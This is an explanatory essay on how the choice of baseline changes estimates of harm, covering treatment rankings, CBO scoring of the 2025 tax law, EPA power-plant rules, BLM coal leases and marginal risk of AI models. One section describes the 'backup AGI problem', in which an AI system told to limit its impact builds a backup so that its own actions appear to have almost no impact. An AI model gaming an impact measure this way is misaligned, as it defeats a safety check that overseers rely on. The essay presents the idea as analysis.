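If the outcome numbers serve as utilities, all three options have the same expected utility, 3.5. For no treatment, the calculation is (1/6 × 1) + (5/6 × 4) = 3.5.

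The probabilities alone do not determine how many patients a change of treatment would harm, because nobody knows which patients would have had which outcome under another treatment. But they do set limits. Strong antibiotics harm a patient who would otherwise have kept latent TB but develops resistant TB instead. Half of the patients on strong antibiotics develop resistant TB. At one extreme, these include all of the one-sixth who would have died untreated, who are better off with resistant TB, so only a third of patients are harmed. At the other extreme, they include none of them and the treatment harms half. The same reasoning gives limits for the other pairs:

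| Change of treatment | Share who benefit | Share harmed |
|---|---|---|
| From none to strong antibiotics | 1/2 to 2/3 | 1/3 to 1/2 |
| From strong to weak antibiotics | 1/2 to 2/3 | 1/3 to 1/2 |
| From none to weak antibiotics | 1/6 to 1/3 | 2/3 to 5/6 |

Suppose doctors adopt a new treatment whenever it benefits at least as many patients as it harms, compared with the current one. They will move from no treatment to strong antibiotics, and later from strong to weak ones. But compared with no treatment, weak antibiotics harm at least twice as many patients as they benefit, so by the same rule the doctors should then stop treating, which starts the cycle again.

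The uncertainty about individual patients is not what causes the circle. Here are six patients whose outcomes under every option are known:

| Patients | No treatment | Strong antibiotics | Weak antibiotics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| 2 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The table follows an example in Sawant and Stensrud's appendix, with one correction. The appendix lists the two patients in the third row as fully cured on weak antibiotics, which would make the cure rate one-half instead of one-sixth. Giving those patients outcome 3 instead makes the table match the stated probabilities and produces the reported result. Four of the six patients do better on strong antibiotics than on nothing, four do better on weak than on strong, and four do better on nothing than on weak.

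### Where the circle comes from

Sawant and Stensrud blame the circle on the rule because it counts patients without considering how much each one gains or loses. A patient who escapes death and one who escapes nausea each add one to the count of those who benefit. If the doctors instead added up the sizes of the gains and losses with equal weights, they would be comparing expected utilities, and a circle would be impossible.

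The rule also uses a new baseline for each comparison, because the doctors always compare a treatment with the one they currently use. A single fixed baseline would give each treatment one harm count, and ranking treatments by that count cannot produce a circle. But in this example, the choice of baseline would determine which option ranks first. Among the six patients, strong antibiotics harm two and weak antibiotics harm four compared with no treatment, so giving no treatment ranks first. If either antibiotic treatment is the baseline instead, that treatment ranks first, because an option never harms anyone compared with itself.

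Giving harm more weight doesn't solve the problem. Sawant and Stensrud also consider a rule that gives harm to one patient the same weight as benefit to w patients. For the six patients, no change of treatment satisfies this rule once w exceeds 2. The doctors then stop cycling through treatments, but they stay with whichever one they started with.

Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, reply that caring about counterfactuals need not be incoherent, because each pairwise comparison is a different situation with different alternatives. A doctor choosing among three treatments can score each one against both of the others at once, rather than comparing them in pairs. Each treatment then has a single score, so the treatments can be ranked consistently.

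That answers the charge of incoherence, but it may not help the doctor much. One natural way to score a treatment is to count how often it gives a patient a better outcome than a rival does. Each treatment wins six of its twelve comparisons across the six patients, so all three tie. Koch and colleagues also show that replacing a third option can reverse the order of the other two under scores of this general kind.

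They state exactly when pairwise comparisons can never form a circle, assuming that the doctor applies one utility function to every pair and that it doesn't matter which treatment in a pair comes first. The utility must be the sum of a value for the outcome that occurs and a term that is the same whichever treatment the doctor chooses. That term cancels, just as a fixed baseline does. A pairwise rule therefore avoids circles in every case only if it ranks treatments as if the counterfactual outcomes did not matter.

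### Ranking by expected utility

Sawant and Stensrud recommend ranking treatments by expected utility. This always gives a consistent order. Doctors can estimate expected utility from ordinary trials, which measure how often each outcome occurs under each treatment, without knowing what would have happened to the same patient on another treatment.

They do need to decide how much better one outcome is than another. Sawant and Stensrud try two further scales, both of which keep the six outcomes in the same order:

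| Utilities of outcomes 1 to 6 | No treatment | Strong antibiotics | Weak antibiotics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 0, 3, 4, 5, 9, 10 | 4.2 | 6.0 | 5.0 |
| 0, 1, 5, 8, 9, 10 | 6.7 | 5.0 | 5.8 |

On the second scale, a cure is much better than any form of TB, and strong antibiotics rank first. On the third, resistance to strong antibiotics is almost as bad as death, and no treatment ranks first. The three options can be ranked in any order by choosing a suitable scale. This still seems an improvement, because people can argue openly about how bad resistant TB is, and health economists have methods for measuring it.

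The remedy has a drawback for anyone who thinks that harming a person is worse than failing to benefit them. In the example from Richens and colleagues, treatments 1 and 2 both have an 80% survival rate, so a doctor who ranks by expected utility has no reason to prefer treatment 1, which never kills. Adding a penalty for deaths on treatment 2 would help in that case, but Richens and colleagues prove that no fixed scoring of actions and outcomes can avoid needless harm in general. Under mild conditions, whatever the scoring, the effects of the actions could change so that the best-scoring action does more harm than another with at least as much expected utility.

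How much that drawback matters depends on the case. Koch and colleagues discuss an objection by the statisticians Gelman and Mikhaeil based on Russian roulette. A player must choose between a gun that kills with probability 1/6 and one that kills with probability 1/7. If the more dangerous gun is the default and the two guns' results are independent, switching to the safer gun has a 6/42 chance of saving the player and a 5/42 chance of killing a player who would have lived. If a death caused by switching counts twice as much as a life saved, the player should keep the more dangerous gun, which is absurd.

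Koch and colleagues reply by applying the same numbers to cash bail. About 83% of arrestees would avoid rearrest if released, and 86% would if the judge imposed bail. Assuming independence again, bail would prevent rearrest for about 14% of arrestees but cause it for about 12%. A judge might reasonably refuse to use the state's power in a way that causes so many rearrests, even though it would slightly reduce the total.

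The roulette player has only their own survival at stake and cannot know which gun would spare them, so the extra penalty on harm does not serve their interests. Similarly, a patient who cares only about surviving has no reason to prefer treatment 1 or treatment 2. Penalising harm therefore needs another justification, such as a special responsibility that doctors and judges bear for the injuries they cause.

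## How can the same law be reported as a large cost and as a saving?

In June 2025, Senator Jeff Merkley, the senior Democrat on the Senate Budget Committee, asked the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) about the finance title of a large tax and spending bill. The CBO is the nonpartisan agency that estimates the cost of bills for the US Congress, and the finance title is the part of the bill that covers taxes and health programmes such as Medicaid. In its reply of 29 June, *Estimated Budgetary Effects of Title VII, Finance* (2025), the CBO estimated that the title would add nearly $3.5 trillion to federal deficits over 2025–2034. A footnote estimates that the same title would reduce deficits by $0.3 trillion when measured against a different baseline.

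President Trump signed the bill on 4 July as Public Law 119-21. Later that month, the CBO (2025) estimated that the whole law would add $3.39 trillion to deficits over the same ten years. It also published a second estimate, in which the law would reduce deficits by $366 billion. The Washington Examiner's *CBO says ‘big, beautiful bill’ will add $3.4 trillion to deficits* (2025) reported both. The two estimates cover the same tax rates and spending, but they differ in the deficits the CBO assumed would occur without the law.

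### Two forecasts of the same taxes

In 2017, Congress cut taxes but set many of the cuts to expire after 2025. The CBO's usual forecast is a current-law baseline, which assumes that tax and spending laws generally stay as they are, including their expiry dates. In *The Budget and Economic Outlook* (January 2025), the CBO projects that federal revenue will rise from 17.1% of GDP in 2025 to 18.2% in 2027, partly because the 2017 cuts end. A law that prevents this rise therefore counts as a cost against this baseline.

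A current-policy baseline assumes that the tax cuts continue. It resembles a present-state baseline but holds only the tax rules fixed, letting incomes and population grow. A budget resolution had allowed Lindsey Graham, the Republican chairman of the Senate Budget Committee, to adjust the Senate's baseline in this way. For its estimate of 28 June, the CBO (2025) measured the bill against a baseline that already included the extension of 26 provisions of the 2017 act, using effects calculated by Congress's tax staff. The extensions therefore added no cost to the estimate, which covered only the bill's other effects.

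The Committee for Responsible Federal Budget's *CBO Score Shows Senate OBBBA Adds Over $3.9 Trillion to Debt* converted that estimate back to current law, which makes it possible to compare two versions of the legislation:

| Change in deficits, 2025–2034 | Against current law | Against current policy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate bill of 27 June | +$3,253 billion | −$508 billion | $3,761 billion |
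| Law as signed on 4 July | +$3,394 billion | −$366 billion | $3,760 billion |

The gap between the two estimates is the estimated cost of continuing the 26 provisions, so it hardly changes from one version of the bill to the other. All of it is in the finance title, and the other nine titles have the same effect against either baseline, to the nearest billion dollars. The last changes before the vote made the law about $140 billion more expensive against either baseline, because the baseline cancels when one version's estimate is subtracted from the other's.

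*Senate tax bill would add $3.3 trillion to U.S. deficits, CBO says* (Dillard, 2025) described the $508 billion as a cost, although the CBO's table records a saving. Even measured against current policy, the Senate bill added $492 billion to deficits in 2025–2029, then reduced them by about $1 trillion over the next five years.

The White House's Office of Management and Budget reported a larger saving. Its *2025 Statutory Pay-As-You-Go Act Annual Report* (2026) records a saving of $1.4 trillion from the law over 2025–2035 and lists $5.8 trillion of tax relief on a separate line. Together, the two lines amount to a net cost of $4.4 trillion.

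The extra year accounts for only part of the difference from the CBO's figures. Through 2034, the tax relief on that separate line is about $5.1 trillion, well above the $3.76 trillion gap in the CBO's estimates. The two offices may have counted different provisions or forecast revenue differently. The term "current policy" therefore doesn't fully describe a baseline without a list of the policies it includes.

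### The case for each baseline

The best argument for a current-policy baseline is that it matches what taxpayers experience. Someone who hears that Congress has passed $4.5 trillion of tax cuts may expect to pay much less next year, but most of that total comes from extending existing tax cuts. The Office of Management and Budget argues that the current-law baseline "does not properly represent the current policy outlook". It may be right about the outlook, because Republicans controlled Congress and the presidency and wanted the cuts to continue. If this bill had failed, they would probably have tried to pass another.

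However, a forecast of how Congress will vote is a poor baseline for helping Congress decide how to vote. It makes the extension look free because senators are likely to approve it, and the more determined they are to do so, the stronger the case for leaving out the cost. Similarly, when a company's office lease is about to end, the directors may be certain to renew it and the staff will notice no change, but signing still commits the company to years of rent. An estimate of zero would not help the directors decide whether the company can afford it.

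Supporters of the current-policy baseline can also point out that the CBO's usual baseline generally assumes that funding for the armed forces and many other programmes will continue and rise with inflation, even though Congress has to approve it every year. It seems inconsistent to assume that a defence budget will be renewed but a tax cut will not. However, Congress limits the total its committees can spend in a year, and annual funding counts in full against that limit when Congress approves it, even if the baseline already assumed it. Under the current-policy baseline, the tax cuts faced no similar limit.

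Comparing a law with the current-law baseline shows what a vote changes. Without a new law, the 2017 tax cuts would have ended after 2025, and the revenue lost by extending them would have been available to reduce borrowing or pay for something else. Statutes also specify how the CBO must construct this baseline, which makes it harder for a majority to change it to get a lower estimate.

The main weakness of a current-law baseline is that it takes expiry dates literally. A Congress that expects its tax cuts to last can write an early expiry date into the law and report a lower cost. This would matter less if a later Congress had to report the cost of extending the cuts.

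### A cost that neither decision includes

Let A be total deficits without the 2017 tax cuts, B the deficits if the cuts end after 2025, and C the deficits if they continue. Under current law, the estimate in 2017 is B − A and the estimate of an extension in 2025 is C − B. Together they give the full cost of the tax cuts:

(B − A) + (C − B) = C − A

If Congress switches to current policy in 2025, the second estimate becomes C − C, which is zero:

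(B − A) + (C − C) = B − A

The reported cost of both decisions now leaves out the cost of the later years, C − B. It was left out in 2017 because the cuts were going to end, and in 2025 because they were assumed to continue.

Suppose a tax cut costs $100 billion a year from 2018 to 2034, and the original law ends it after 2025. The table shows what each Congress would report, in billions of dollars:

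| Baseline in 2017 | Baseline in 2025 | Cost reported in 2017 | Cost reported in 2025 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current law | Current law | 800 | 900 | 1,700 |
| Current policy | Current policy | 1,700 | 0 | 1,700 |
| Current law | Current policy | 800 | 0 | 800 |
| Current policy | Current law | 1,700 | 900 | 2,600 |

Either convention gives the right total if Congress uses it both times. A consistent current-policy approach would have treated the cuts as lasting from the start and reported the whole cost in 2017. Switching from law to policy loses $900 billion, and switching the other way counts it twice. (The table ignores the ten-year limit on official estimates, which would also cut off the later years of a permanent tax cut.)

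The third row describes what happened. Congress passed the 2017 act through reconciliation, a special procedure for budget bills, and Dillard reports that Congress had never used a current-policy baseline in that procedure before 2025. For the 26 provisions, the missing amount over 2025–2034 is the gap of about $3.76 trillion.

The same thing could happen again with the 2025 law, because some of its provisions are temporary. For example, it raises the cap on deductions for state and local taxes to $40,000 for only five years. *CBO Estimates the Fiscal Impact of the One Big Beautiful Bill*, from the think tank American Action Forum, cites a later CBO estimate that the law will add $4.1 trillion to deficits, and about $858 billion more if its temporary provisions become permanent. The $4.1 trillion includes interest on the extra debt, which the CBO's July estimate left out, as *Key Methods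 That CBO Used to Estimate the Macroeconomic Effects* (2026) explains. If a future Congress extends the temporary provisions and measures the extension against current policy, neither law's estimate will include the $858 billion.

In *CBO Confirms the Republicans’ Big Ugly Law Explodes the Deficit* (2025), House Budget Committee Democrats accused Graham of using inconsistent assumptions about expiring policies. The charge seems fair, because the Senate's baseline continued the 2017 provisions past their expiry dates, while the estimate treated the new law's temporary provisions as ending on time.

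### What depended on the choice

Most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to end debate. A reconciliation bill needs only a simple majority to pass, but it must stay within limits Congress sets in a budget resolution. An instruction to increase the deficit by a certain amount is a ceiling, as the Congressional Research Service's *S.Con.Res. 33* (2026) explains for a later resolution. The Finance Committee's ceiling was $1.5 trillion, according to American Action Forum's *A Closer Look at CBO’s Score of the One Big Beautiful Bill*.

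The Byrd Rule is a second limit. It lets senators raise objections to remove provisions from a reconciliation bill, according to Ballotpedia's *Budget reconciliation process in U.S. Congress*. One ground for objecting is that a title of the bill would increase deficits after the period the budget covers.

Merkley asked the CBO two questions that matched these limits: whether the finance title would increase deficits by more than $1.5 trillion, and whether it would increase them after 2034. The CBO answered yes to both when it compared the title with current law. When it used the Senate's baseline instead, it estimated that the title would reduce deficits through 2034 and would not increase them afterwards.

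The Republicans held 53 seats, so if the Senate had applied its limits using current law, they would have needed Democratic votes or a different finance title, perhaps with much larger spending cuts or with tax cuts that expired again. The choice of baseline could affect what became law, just as it affected which plans the hospital managers approved under their rule of approving any plan that "saves lives".

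The choice of baseline could also have triggered automatic spending cuts. A 2010 statute requires these cuts when new tax and spending laws add to deficits. The statute sets its own baseline, which counts extending the 2017 tax cuts as a cost. The Office of Management and Budget objected to that baseline but followed it, and recorded an average cost of $444 billion a year over ten years for all the laws passed in 2025. Congress then passed a law in November that set the recorded balance to zero, so no spending cuts followed.

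### A rule that costs lives or saves them

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) faced a similar choice over pollution from power plants. In 2015, under President Obama, it issued the Clean Power Plan to reduce the plants' carbon dioxide emissions. Burning less coal also reduces the fine particles that cause heart and lung disease, so the plan was expected to save lives. The Supreme Court suspended it in February 2016, before it took effect. Under President Trump, the EPA proposed a replacement in 2018 and issued the final version in June 2019. The replacement, called the Affordable Clean Energy rule, relied on making coal plants more efficient.

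| EPA analysis | Baseline | Premature deaths a year around 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean Power Plan, 2015 | No plan | 1,500 to 3,600 fewer |
| Proposed replacement, 2018 | Clean Power Plan | 470 to 1,400 more |
| Final replacement, 2019 | No plan | 50 to 122 fewer |

The first row comes from Quartz's *Trump's new EPA coal regulations could lead to up to 1,400 more premature deaths a year*. TheSkimm gives the full range for the 2018 proposal. E&E News' *Cost of ACE could eclipse benefits by $980M* explains that the proposal would have left more coal-fired plants open than the old plan. *Cooking the Books While Cooking the Planet* (Bryner, 2019) cites a maximum of 1,000 deaths from the same proposal. The difference may arise because the EPA analysed three versions of the replacement, along with repeal alone (EPA fact sheet, 2018).

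The 2019 range is from a fact sheet on the EPA's *Regulatory Impact Analysis for the Affordable Clean Energy Rule (ACE)* (2019). It compares the new rule with a future in which the federal government does not regulate carbon dioxide from existing power plants under the same section of the Clean Air Act.

Changing the baseline made the Clean Power Plan's replacement look better for health but worse for industry. The new rule would count as saving companies the cost of complying with the old plan if compared with that plan, but compared with no plan, it imposed new costs, which the EPA estimated at $280 million in 2030. American Action Forum's *Understanding Why the EPA's Clean Power Plan Replacement Is Regulatory* notes that this turned what had looked like a major deregulatory action into a regulatory one. Combining the lives saved from the 2019 analysis with the avoided costs from the 2018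 one would credit the new rule with both advantages, even though they depend on different baselines.

### Why the deaths disappeared

The EPA repealed the old plan and issued the new rule in the same action, but analysed them as two steps. Its *Regulatory Impact Analysis for the Repeal of the Clean Power Plan* (2019) states that the new rule takes effect only after repeal, and therefore compares it with a world without the old plan. This is legitimate as long as the analysis also includes the first step:

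(no plan − old plan) + (replacement − no plan) = replacement − old plan

The EPA did estimate the effect of the first step, repealing the old plan. It concluded that emissions would have fallen just as far without the plan, so repealing it would cause no extra deaths. Unlike the switch of tax baselines, this method does not automatically leave a cost out of both steps. Bryner complains that the agency compared its rule with "a baseline of nothing", but it matters more whether the estimate of zero for repeal was right.

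There is good evidence that the old plan's effect had shrunk. Coal plants were closing as gas and renewable energy became cheaper, and power companies had promised further emissions cuts. The old plan aimed to cut carbon dioxide from power plants to 32% below its 2005 level by 2030. The EPA expected emissions to fall by as much as 35% with the new rule, but attributed only 11 million tons of the reduction in 2030 to the rule. The EPA also repealed the old plan because it concluded that the plan exceeded the agency's legal authority. If that was correct, keeping the plan was not a real option.

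The estimate of zero still depended on several assumptions. For example, the EPA assumed that states would be more likely to trade emissions allowances than it had previously thought. A state that missed its target could then buy allowances from a state that had done better than required, and total emissions might not need to fall. The plan would have more effect without trading, because a state that missed its target would have to cut its own emissions.

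An emissions limit can also be valuable even if emissions will probably stay below it. Suppose there was a one-in-five chance that gas would become expensive enough for coal plants to run more and exceed the old plan's limits, and that the plan would then have prevented 1,000 deaths a year. The plan would most likely have prevented no deaths, but on average it would have prevented 200 a year. Repealing it would therefore cause more deaths, on average, than the 50 to 122 that the EPA expected its replacement to prevent.

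## Does a harm disappear if someone else would have caused it anyway?

The EPA estimated that repealing the Clean Power Plan would cause no deaths, because power companies were going to cut their emissions anyway. A planner can similarly argue that if a harmful plan doesn't go ahead, somebody else will do the same damage. Economists call this substitution. If substitution would be complete, the plan's effect against a no-action baseline is zero, however much harm follows from it.

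### Two billion tons of coal

The federal Bureau of Land Management (BLM) controls much of the coal in Wyoming's Powder River Basin. In 2010 it finished an environmental review of four proposed leases there. The tracts held about two billion tons of recoverable coal, as Judge Briscoe recounts in *WildEarth Guardians v. United States Bureau of Land Management* (2017). Leasing them would keep one existing mine open for about four more years and another for about nine. The two mines produced 230 million tons a year, nearly a fifth of American output. Burning the coal from the new leases would release about 382 million tons of carbon dioxide a year, equal to roughly 6% of US emissions in 2008.

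Nobody in the case disputed these figures. But the law required BLM to compare issuing the leases with issuing none, and BLM concluded that national emissions would be the same either way because other mines would replace the coal. It relied on forecasts that demand for electricity would grow and that coal would remain the largest source of electricity. Those forecasts are evidence that power companies would still want coal, but not that they would buy just as much after losing a fifth of the supply.

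The environmental group WildEarth Guardians had objected during the review that other mines would struggle to replace so much coal at the same price, which would make cleaner sources of power more competitive. The group and the Sierra Club sued. They lost in the district court but won in 2017 at the Tenth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Wyoming.

The appeals court found no evidence for BLM's claim in the agency's records. BLM had not examined how much coal other mines could produce, how fast they could produce it or how much more it would cost. It had also written that the replacement coal would probably be "more costly", without considering that power companies might then buy less. One of the government forecasts it cited included a scenario in which coal cost 52% more than expected in 2030 and the country used 16% less. In another scenario, coal cost 29% less and the country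 used 7% more.

The court also held that the assumption was irrational in itself, because it contradicted basic principles of supply and demand. Courts sometimes let an agency assume an effect is zero. In 1983, the Supreme Court allowed nuclear regulators to assume that permanent waste stores would never leak, partly because little depended on the assumption and the regulators had overstated other harms. BLM, however, relied entirely on its assumption to treat the two options as equal for the climate. Judge Baldock, who declined to join the majority's remarks on climate science, agreed that BLM's economics was wrong.

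The ruling did not require BLM to refuse the leases. Under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), an agency may choose the more harmful option if it discloses the harm and gives rational reasons. The court ordered BLM to revise its analysis but left the leases in force, partly because companies were already mining three of the four tracts.

### How much of the supply would others replace?

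The answer depends on how strongly buyers and other producers respond to price. A price elasticity is the percentage change in a quantity for each 1% change in its price. Let d be the size of the elasticity of demand and s the size of the elasticity of supply.

Suppose people use Q tons of coal a year and a new mine adds N tons. The price falls by some fraction p. Buyers then use dpQ more tons, and the other mines, which now earn less per ton, produce spQ fewer. The price settles where the extra consumption equals the new coal minus the coal that other mines no longer produce:

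dpQ = N − spQ

Solving for pQ gives N/(d + s), so

rise in consumption = dpQ = N × d/(d + s)

With d = 0.3 and s = 0.9, a quarter of the new supply adds to consumption. In a market of 1,000 million tons, for example, 100 million new tons lower the price by about 8.3%. Buyers then use 2.5% more coal (25 million tons), and other mines produce 7.5% less (75 million tons). Refusing a lease has the same effects in reverse.

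| Demand response d | Supply response s | Share of new supply that adds to consumption |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0 | 100% |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 50% |
| 0.3 | 0.9 | 25% |
| 0.3 | 3 | 9% |
| 0.3 | unlimited | 0% |
| 0 | 0.9 | 0% |

Full substitution therefore requires either that buyers use the same amount whatever the price (d = 0) or that other producers can supply any missing quantity without a rise in price (s is unlimited). Briscoe makes the same point without the algebra. The two price scenarios in the forecast that BLM cited imply a d between 0.2 and 0.4, which rules out the first condition. BLM's statement that replacement coal would probably cost more rules out the second.

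The formula is only approximate for a change as large as a fifth of national supply, and 0.9 is an illustrative value for s. But if a quarter were the right share, refusing the leases would cut emissions from coal by about 96 million tons of carbon dioxide a year. Power companies would have to replace that coal, and if they burned gas, which releases roughly half as much carbon dioxide for the same amount of power, the net cut would be about 48 million tons. On these assumptions, both BLM's estimate of zero and the full 382 million would be far from the actual cut.

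### What courts and agencies have done since

E&E News' *Court spurns BLM's 'irrational' approach to climate review* described the 2017 ruling as the first major decision by a federal appeals court to address perfect substitution directly. Later disputes over offshore oil have been about partial substitution. The Bureau of Ocean Energy Management (BOEM), which leases the seabed, uses a model called MarketSim to estimate how oil, gas and other energy sources would replace one another with and without a lease sale.

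One such dispute was over whether to count buyers abroad. *Friends of the Earth v. Haaland* (2022) concerned the largest offshore oil and gas lease sale in US history, covering 80.8 million acres of the Gulf of Mexico. BOEM had said it could not estimate the emissions from changes in oil use abroad. The judge replied that an outside researcher, Erickson, had done so using the agency's own figures, according to a Bloomberg Green interview with Erickson. The court cancelled BOEM's approval, but Congress reinstated the sale later that year.

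Foreign buyers matter a great deal because oil is traded worldwide. BOEM did count them for a later sale, Sale 259. It estimated the climate damage at $3.9 billion, of which $2.91 billion came from higher emissions abroad. Counting only American buyers would have left out about three-quarters of the damage.

Even so, the court in *Healthy Gulf v. Haaland* rejected part of that analysis in March 2025. The model's no-leasing baseline came from a 2020 forecast that assumed energy laws would stay as they were, so it left out the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, although BOEM expected that law to change energy supply and demand for decades. BOEM replied that no updated forecast in the right format was available before its deadline. The judge held that BOEM should have made some reasonable estimate or explained why it couldn't.

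Oil companies had also argued that people who use the Gulf coast would suffer exactly the same harms from existing drilling even without the sale. The judge answered that the harms might be the same in kind but not in size.

In May 2025 the Supreme Court made such reviews harder to challenge. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, a case about a proposed railway in Utah, it said that a court need not cancel a project's approval over a flawed review unless it has reason to believe that a fuller review might have led the agency to reject the project. A year later, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia applied this to sale 259 in *Healthy Gulf v. Burgum* (2026). By then BOEM had corrected the baseline in its model, which changed its account of the sale, but had reaffirmed the sale anyway. Oil companies had also paid almost $250 million for the leases. The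 judge sent the matter back to BOEM without cancelling anything.

The official advice to agencies has changed more. The Council on Environmental Quality, the White House office that oversees environmental reviews, told agencies in its *National Environmental Policy Act Guidance on Consideration of Greenhouse Gas Emissions* (2023) not to "simply assume" perfect substitution. Agencies could instead model the market and disclose their assumptions, and could also calculate an upper limit by treating all the fuel as additional, as in the first row of the table above.

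The Council on Environmental Quality cancelled this advice in its *Withdrawal of National Environmental Policy Act Guidance on Consideration of Greenhouse Gas* (2025). It said the guidance conflicted with President Trump's energy policy and relied on earlier presidents' climate orders and on estimates of the social cost of carbon. It did not defend perfect substitution. The guidance had never been legally binding, so its withdrawal did not change the law that the Tenth Circuit had applied.

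Agencies now have another way to avoid the question. In September 2025 the same office advised them that they need not analyse the effects of other projects that are separate in time or place or outside their authority, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Federal Environmental Justice Tracker*. The Bureau of Land Management (BLM) took a similar position that year when it reviewed another lease in the Powder River Basin, for about 441 million tons of coal. A footnote in its *Final Environmental Impact Statement West Antelope III Coal Lease Application* states that, after the Seven County decision, BLM does not have to study the burning of the coal because the agency has no control over it. The review still refers readers to an earlier document that estimates the emissions from burning the coal.

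In 2010 BLM had argued that somebody else would supply the coal, and now it argued that somebody else would burn it. The first argument implied that the leases had zero effect, which critics could test against evidence about prices. If an agency doesn't have to report emissions, as the second argument implied, there may be no figure to test. BLM may be right about its legal duties, but its leases can still affect how much coal power stations burn, even though it has no authority over the stations.

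### When each is the other's backup

Stuart Armstrong noticed an abstract version of the problem. Suppose two AI systems have the same task, and their designers have told each to keep its impact small. Each measures its impact against what would happen if it did nothing. Normally they share the work, but if one stops, the other does all of it.

| Which systems act | Impact on the world |
|---|---|
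| Both | 1 |
| Only the first | 1 |
| Only the second | 1 |
| Neither | 0 |

If the first system did nothing, the second would finish the task, so the first calculates its own impact as 1 − 1 = 0. The second also calculates 0 for itself. But their joint impact is 1 − 0 = 1. AI researchers call this the backup AGI problem. In practice, the second system would not copy the first exactly, so each would calculate an impact close to zero.

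Separate impacts can also add up to more than the joint impact. If the task needs both systems, either one could prevent the whole impact by stopping. Each then has an impact of 1, and the two add up to 2, even though the joint impact is 1.

A system could even create the problem by building its own backup. Adding the backup would at first seem to change little, since the two systems together would do only what the original was going to do alone. From then on, each could treat its own actions as having almost no impact. Two AI companies can reason similarly if each defends releasing a risky model by pointing to the other's model.

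BLM was in a comparable position. In court, Wyoming argued that the replacement coal would come from elsewhere in the Powder River Basin and would be just as cheap. The judges rejected this because BLM had never made the claim itself and had pointed to mines outside the basin. The argument is also weak because BLM controls much of the basin's coal, so some of the replacement would probably depend on its own decisions about other leases. If BLM reviewed each lease separately and assumed each time that the others would supply the replacement coal, it could approve all of them and report no effect on emissions. A Sierra Club lawyer told E&E News that BLM had made this assumption in every coal-lease review for years.

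Under the elasticity formula, the effect of a ton of coal depends on which other decisions the analyst holds fixed. Suppose two-thirds of the supply response of 0.9 comes from mines that depend on BLM leases. If BLM refuses one small lease, all the other mines can respond, and consumption falls by 25% of the lost output. If it refuses all such leases together, only the remaining mines can respond, with a response of 0.3, and consumption falls by about 50% of the lost output. If every coal producer stopped, nobody could replace the coal and the figure would be 100%.

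### Parfit on what people do together

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit describes a case in which two people shoot a man at the same moment. Either shot alone would have killed him. Since the man would still have died if only one of them had fired, the counterfactual account of harm implies that neither of them harmed him.

Parfit thought we should consider what a set of acts does together, as well as the effects of each act separately. An act that makes no difference by itself can still be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm somebody. The two shooters together killed a man who would otherwise have lived, and this makes both acts wrong.

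Someone still has to choose which people belong in the group. If the two shooters and a woman dancing in the next street had all acted differently, the man would have lived, but the dancer had no part in his death. Parfit picks the smallest group whose members would have prevented the harm if they had all acted differently, which excludes the dancer.

But there may be more than one such group. Suppose three people push an empty car off a cliff, and any two of them could have done it. If any two had refused, the car would have stayed where it was, so each of the three possible pairs is a smallest group. All three people belong to at least one pair and so count as having taken part, which is at least a plausible answer.

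Coal is harder because there is no threshold, and each mine closure reduces emissions a little further. An analyst could group the four Wyoming leases, all of BLM's leases or all the coal mines in the world, and could add the power stations and their customers. A small group can make a large harm look trivial, while a very large one could lead an analyst to hold one mine responsible for warming that its owners could do almost nothing to prevent.

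For a report meant to inform a decision, it seems best to choose a group that somebody can direct, or whose members could realistically agree to act differently. For BLM, that means assessing its coal leases together as well as one at a time. An individual mine owner has much less reason to assess the whole basin, unless the owners are negotiating a joint limit on production.

### When "someone else would do it" is a good reason

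Parfit also gives an example in which it is right to rely on a replacement. Rising water has trapped a hundred miners, and four people must stand on a platform to raise the lift that will save them. You could be the fourth, or you could go elsewhere and save ten other people on your own. If you leave, a fifth person will take your place on the platform.

You should leave, because someone else will do the job and 110 people will survive instead of 100. Dividing up the credit would wrongly favor staying, since a quarter of the credit for a hundred lives is 25, which is more than the ten you would save by leaving.

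The shooters could also truthfully say that the man would have died anyway. But together they could have done better, because he would have lived if neither had fired. The five potential rescuers cannot do better than save 110 people, and they achieve that only if you leave. When a harm would disappear if everyone relying on the same excuse acted differently, the excuse may be accurate about each person's effect, but it does not justify what they do together.

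The excuse also has to be factually correct, so you need good evidence that the fifth rescuer exists and will come. Near-complete substitution is most plausible when something fixes the total. If a hospital has money for one more surgeon and several equally good candidates, the one who takes the job adds few operations. If a law caps total emissions and the cap is binding, a power station that closes may free its permits for another. If a rival would have built the same polluting factory five years later, the first builder is still responsible for five extra years of pollution.

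Even a correct prediction that someone else would have caused the harm may not settle whether the act is right. A guard who tortures a prisoner because a colleague would otherwise do it has not increased the prisoner's suffering, but most people would still say the guard acted wrongly. The prediction concerns only the act's effects, and many people think that what they do themselves also matters.

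Anyone who uses substitution to reduce a plan's harms has to apply it to the benefits too. If other mines would supply the same coal at the same price, the Wyoming leases add nothing to the country's electricity supply, and many of the jobs they support would exist at other mines. BLM could reasonably have claimed that its coal was cheaper than the alternatives, which would benefit power companies and their customers. But power companies burn more coal when it is cheaper, so BLM could not claim that benefit and still report no increase in emissions.

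## What is a new AI model's risk compared with?

A company about to release a powerful AI model can argue, much as BLM did about coal, that if a rival's model can already help somebody carry out a serious attack, one more such model may add very little danger. Many large developers publish safety frameworks, which set out what they will do if a model becomes dangerous. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, these frameworks focus on a few severe and irreversible risks and set thresholds at which a company may pause until it has adequate safeguards. The argument matters because whether a model reaches a threshold can depend on what the company compares it with.

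Absolute risk is the total risk, and marginal risk is the risk a model adds relative to a baseline. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), argues that marginal risk is generally easier to measure. Catastrophes are rare, so there is little evidence about how likely they are, but testers can still check whether one model helps an attacker more than another. *MARIA* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar case for comparing an AI system with the process it replaces when nobody knows the right answers needed to score either one.

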